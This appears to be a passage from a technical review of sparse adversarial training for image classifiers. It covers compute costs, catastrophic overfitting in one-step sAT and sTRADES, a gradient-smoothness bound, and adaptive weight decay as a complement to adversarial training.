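Results for sAT vary considerably between training runs. The CIFAR-10 network trained for 15 pixels had a robust accuracy of 37.6% at that budget, while the one trained for 20 pixels had 47.2% at 15 pixels in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, on 1,000 images. Sampling error can't explain this 9.6-point gap. Zhong and colleagues also describe sAT as relatively unstable.

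### Computation and one-step training

Zhong and colleagues report how long their attacks take but not how long training takes. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes gives a rough estimate. An ordinary weight update then takes the equivalent of three forward passes, and the 20 attack iterations add 60, so sAT needs about 21 times as much compute per batch as ordinary training. sTRADES also processes the clean image, which raises this to about 22 times. Dense adversarial training with a seven-step attack needs about eight times as much compute as ordinary training, and weight decay adds almost nothing.

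Reducing the attack to one iteration would cut sAT's computation to about twice that of ordinary training, but it removes the protection. In their 2025 work on fast training, Zhong and colleagues measured a robust accuracy under sAA of 0.0% for one-step sAT, compared with 36.2% for the 20-step version. For sTRADES, the figures were 31.0% with one step and 61.7% with 20.

Networks trained with one-step sAT learn to resist only the one-step attack used in training, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. One network trained with a 20-pixel budget correctly classified 77.5% of clean images but 90.4% of images changed by one-step sPGD, so the attack had made the images easier to classify. Training with a 120-pixel budget instead reduced clean accuracy to 32.5% and left accuracy under sAA at 0.0%.

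Zhong and colleagues then checked whether the one-step attack had chosen the right pixels but changed them too much, which is the usual cause of this failure under dense attacks. They blended each attacked image with its original, but even the most effective blend only lowered the accuracy of the network trained with 20 pixels to 69.1%, far from making it misclassify every image. The one-step attack was changing the wrong pixels, so remedies that adjust the size of the change don't solve the problem.

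Sparse attacks also make the training objective less smooth. When the weights change slightly, the worst attack on an image can jump to entirely different pixels. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the worst changes for weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. Zhong and colleagues prove that the gradients of the adversarial loss with respect to the weights can differ by at most

$$A\|\theta_1-\theta_2\|+B\|\delta_1-\delta_2\|+C,$$

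where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on how smooth the network is. The second term need not vanish when the two sets of weights are almost the same. On CIFAR-10, two 120-pixel attacks in different places can be an L2 distance of 26.8 apart. For dense attacks, the distance is at most 3.5 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and at most 1 with an L2 limit of 0.5. This is only an upper bound, but it fits the large swings in clean accuracy that they observed during one-step training.

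Fast-LS-$l_0$ smooths the loss with soft labels and a TRADES-style objective. This reportedly prevents catastrophic overfitting and greatly narrows the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

### Weight decay as a partner

Sparse adversarial training already includes some weight decay. Zhong and colleagues kept its strength fixed for sAT and sTRADES, so their results don't show how much weight decay contributes.

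Ghiasi and colleagues, who work on dense attacks, replace the fixed strength with an adaptive one. Their aim is to reduce robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on test images falls late in adversarial training while it keeps rising on training images. Adaptive weight decay keeps the pull of the penalty on the weights in a constant ratio $\rho$ to the pull of the classification loss. With the squared L2 penalty, the strength at step $t$ is

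$$\lambda_t=\frac{\rho\,\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2}{2\,\|\theta_t\|_2}.$$

The defender chooses $\rho$ once. If the loss gradient halves in length and the weights stay the same, $\lambda_t$ halves too. If the weights halve in length and the gradient stays the same, $\lambda_t$ doubles, so the penalty becomes stronger on weights that are already small.

Batch normalisation changes this relation, because halving the weights then doubles the gradient and so quadruples $\lambda_t$. With a fixed $\lambda$, each step turns the weights by about $2\sqrt{\eta\lambda}$ radians, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adaptive decay changes this angle to about $2\rho$, which doesn't depend on $\eta$. This analysis simplifies training, but it agrees with Ghiasi and colleagues' finding that adaptive decay is less sensitive to the learning rate.

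They report that adaptive decay improved robust accuracy under dense attacks by 10% on CIFAR-10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, relative to the best fixed decay they found. These are relative gains, so a 10% improvement would raise a network's robust accuracy from 50% to 55%. This is much better evidence about weight decay than the 2018 comparison between a small network and a WideResNet, because it compares adaptive decay with a well-tuned fixed value. But every network was adversarially trained, so the result only supports using weight decay alongside adversarial training.

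Published tests of adaptive weight decay under Sparse-RS, sAA or GRS are hard to find. Testing it on networks trained with dense perturbations, against 20-pixel attacks, would reveal little, since a 10% relative gain on a robust accuracy of 7% is only 0.7 points, about the sampling error with 2,000 images. The same relative gain for sTRADES would be about 6 points, so sparse adversarial training is a better setting, as long as the attacks include patches and both kinds of decay are tested over several training runs.
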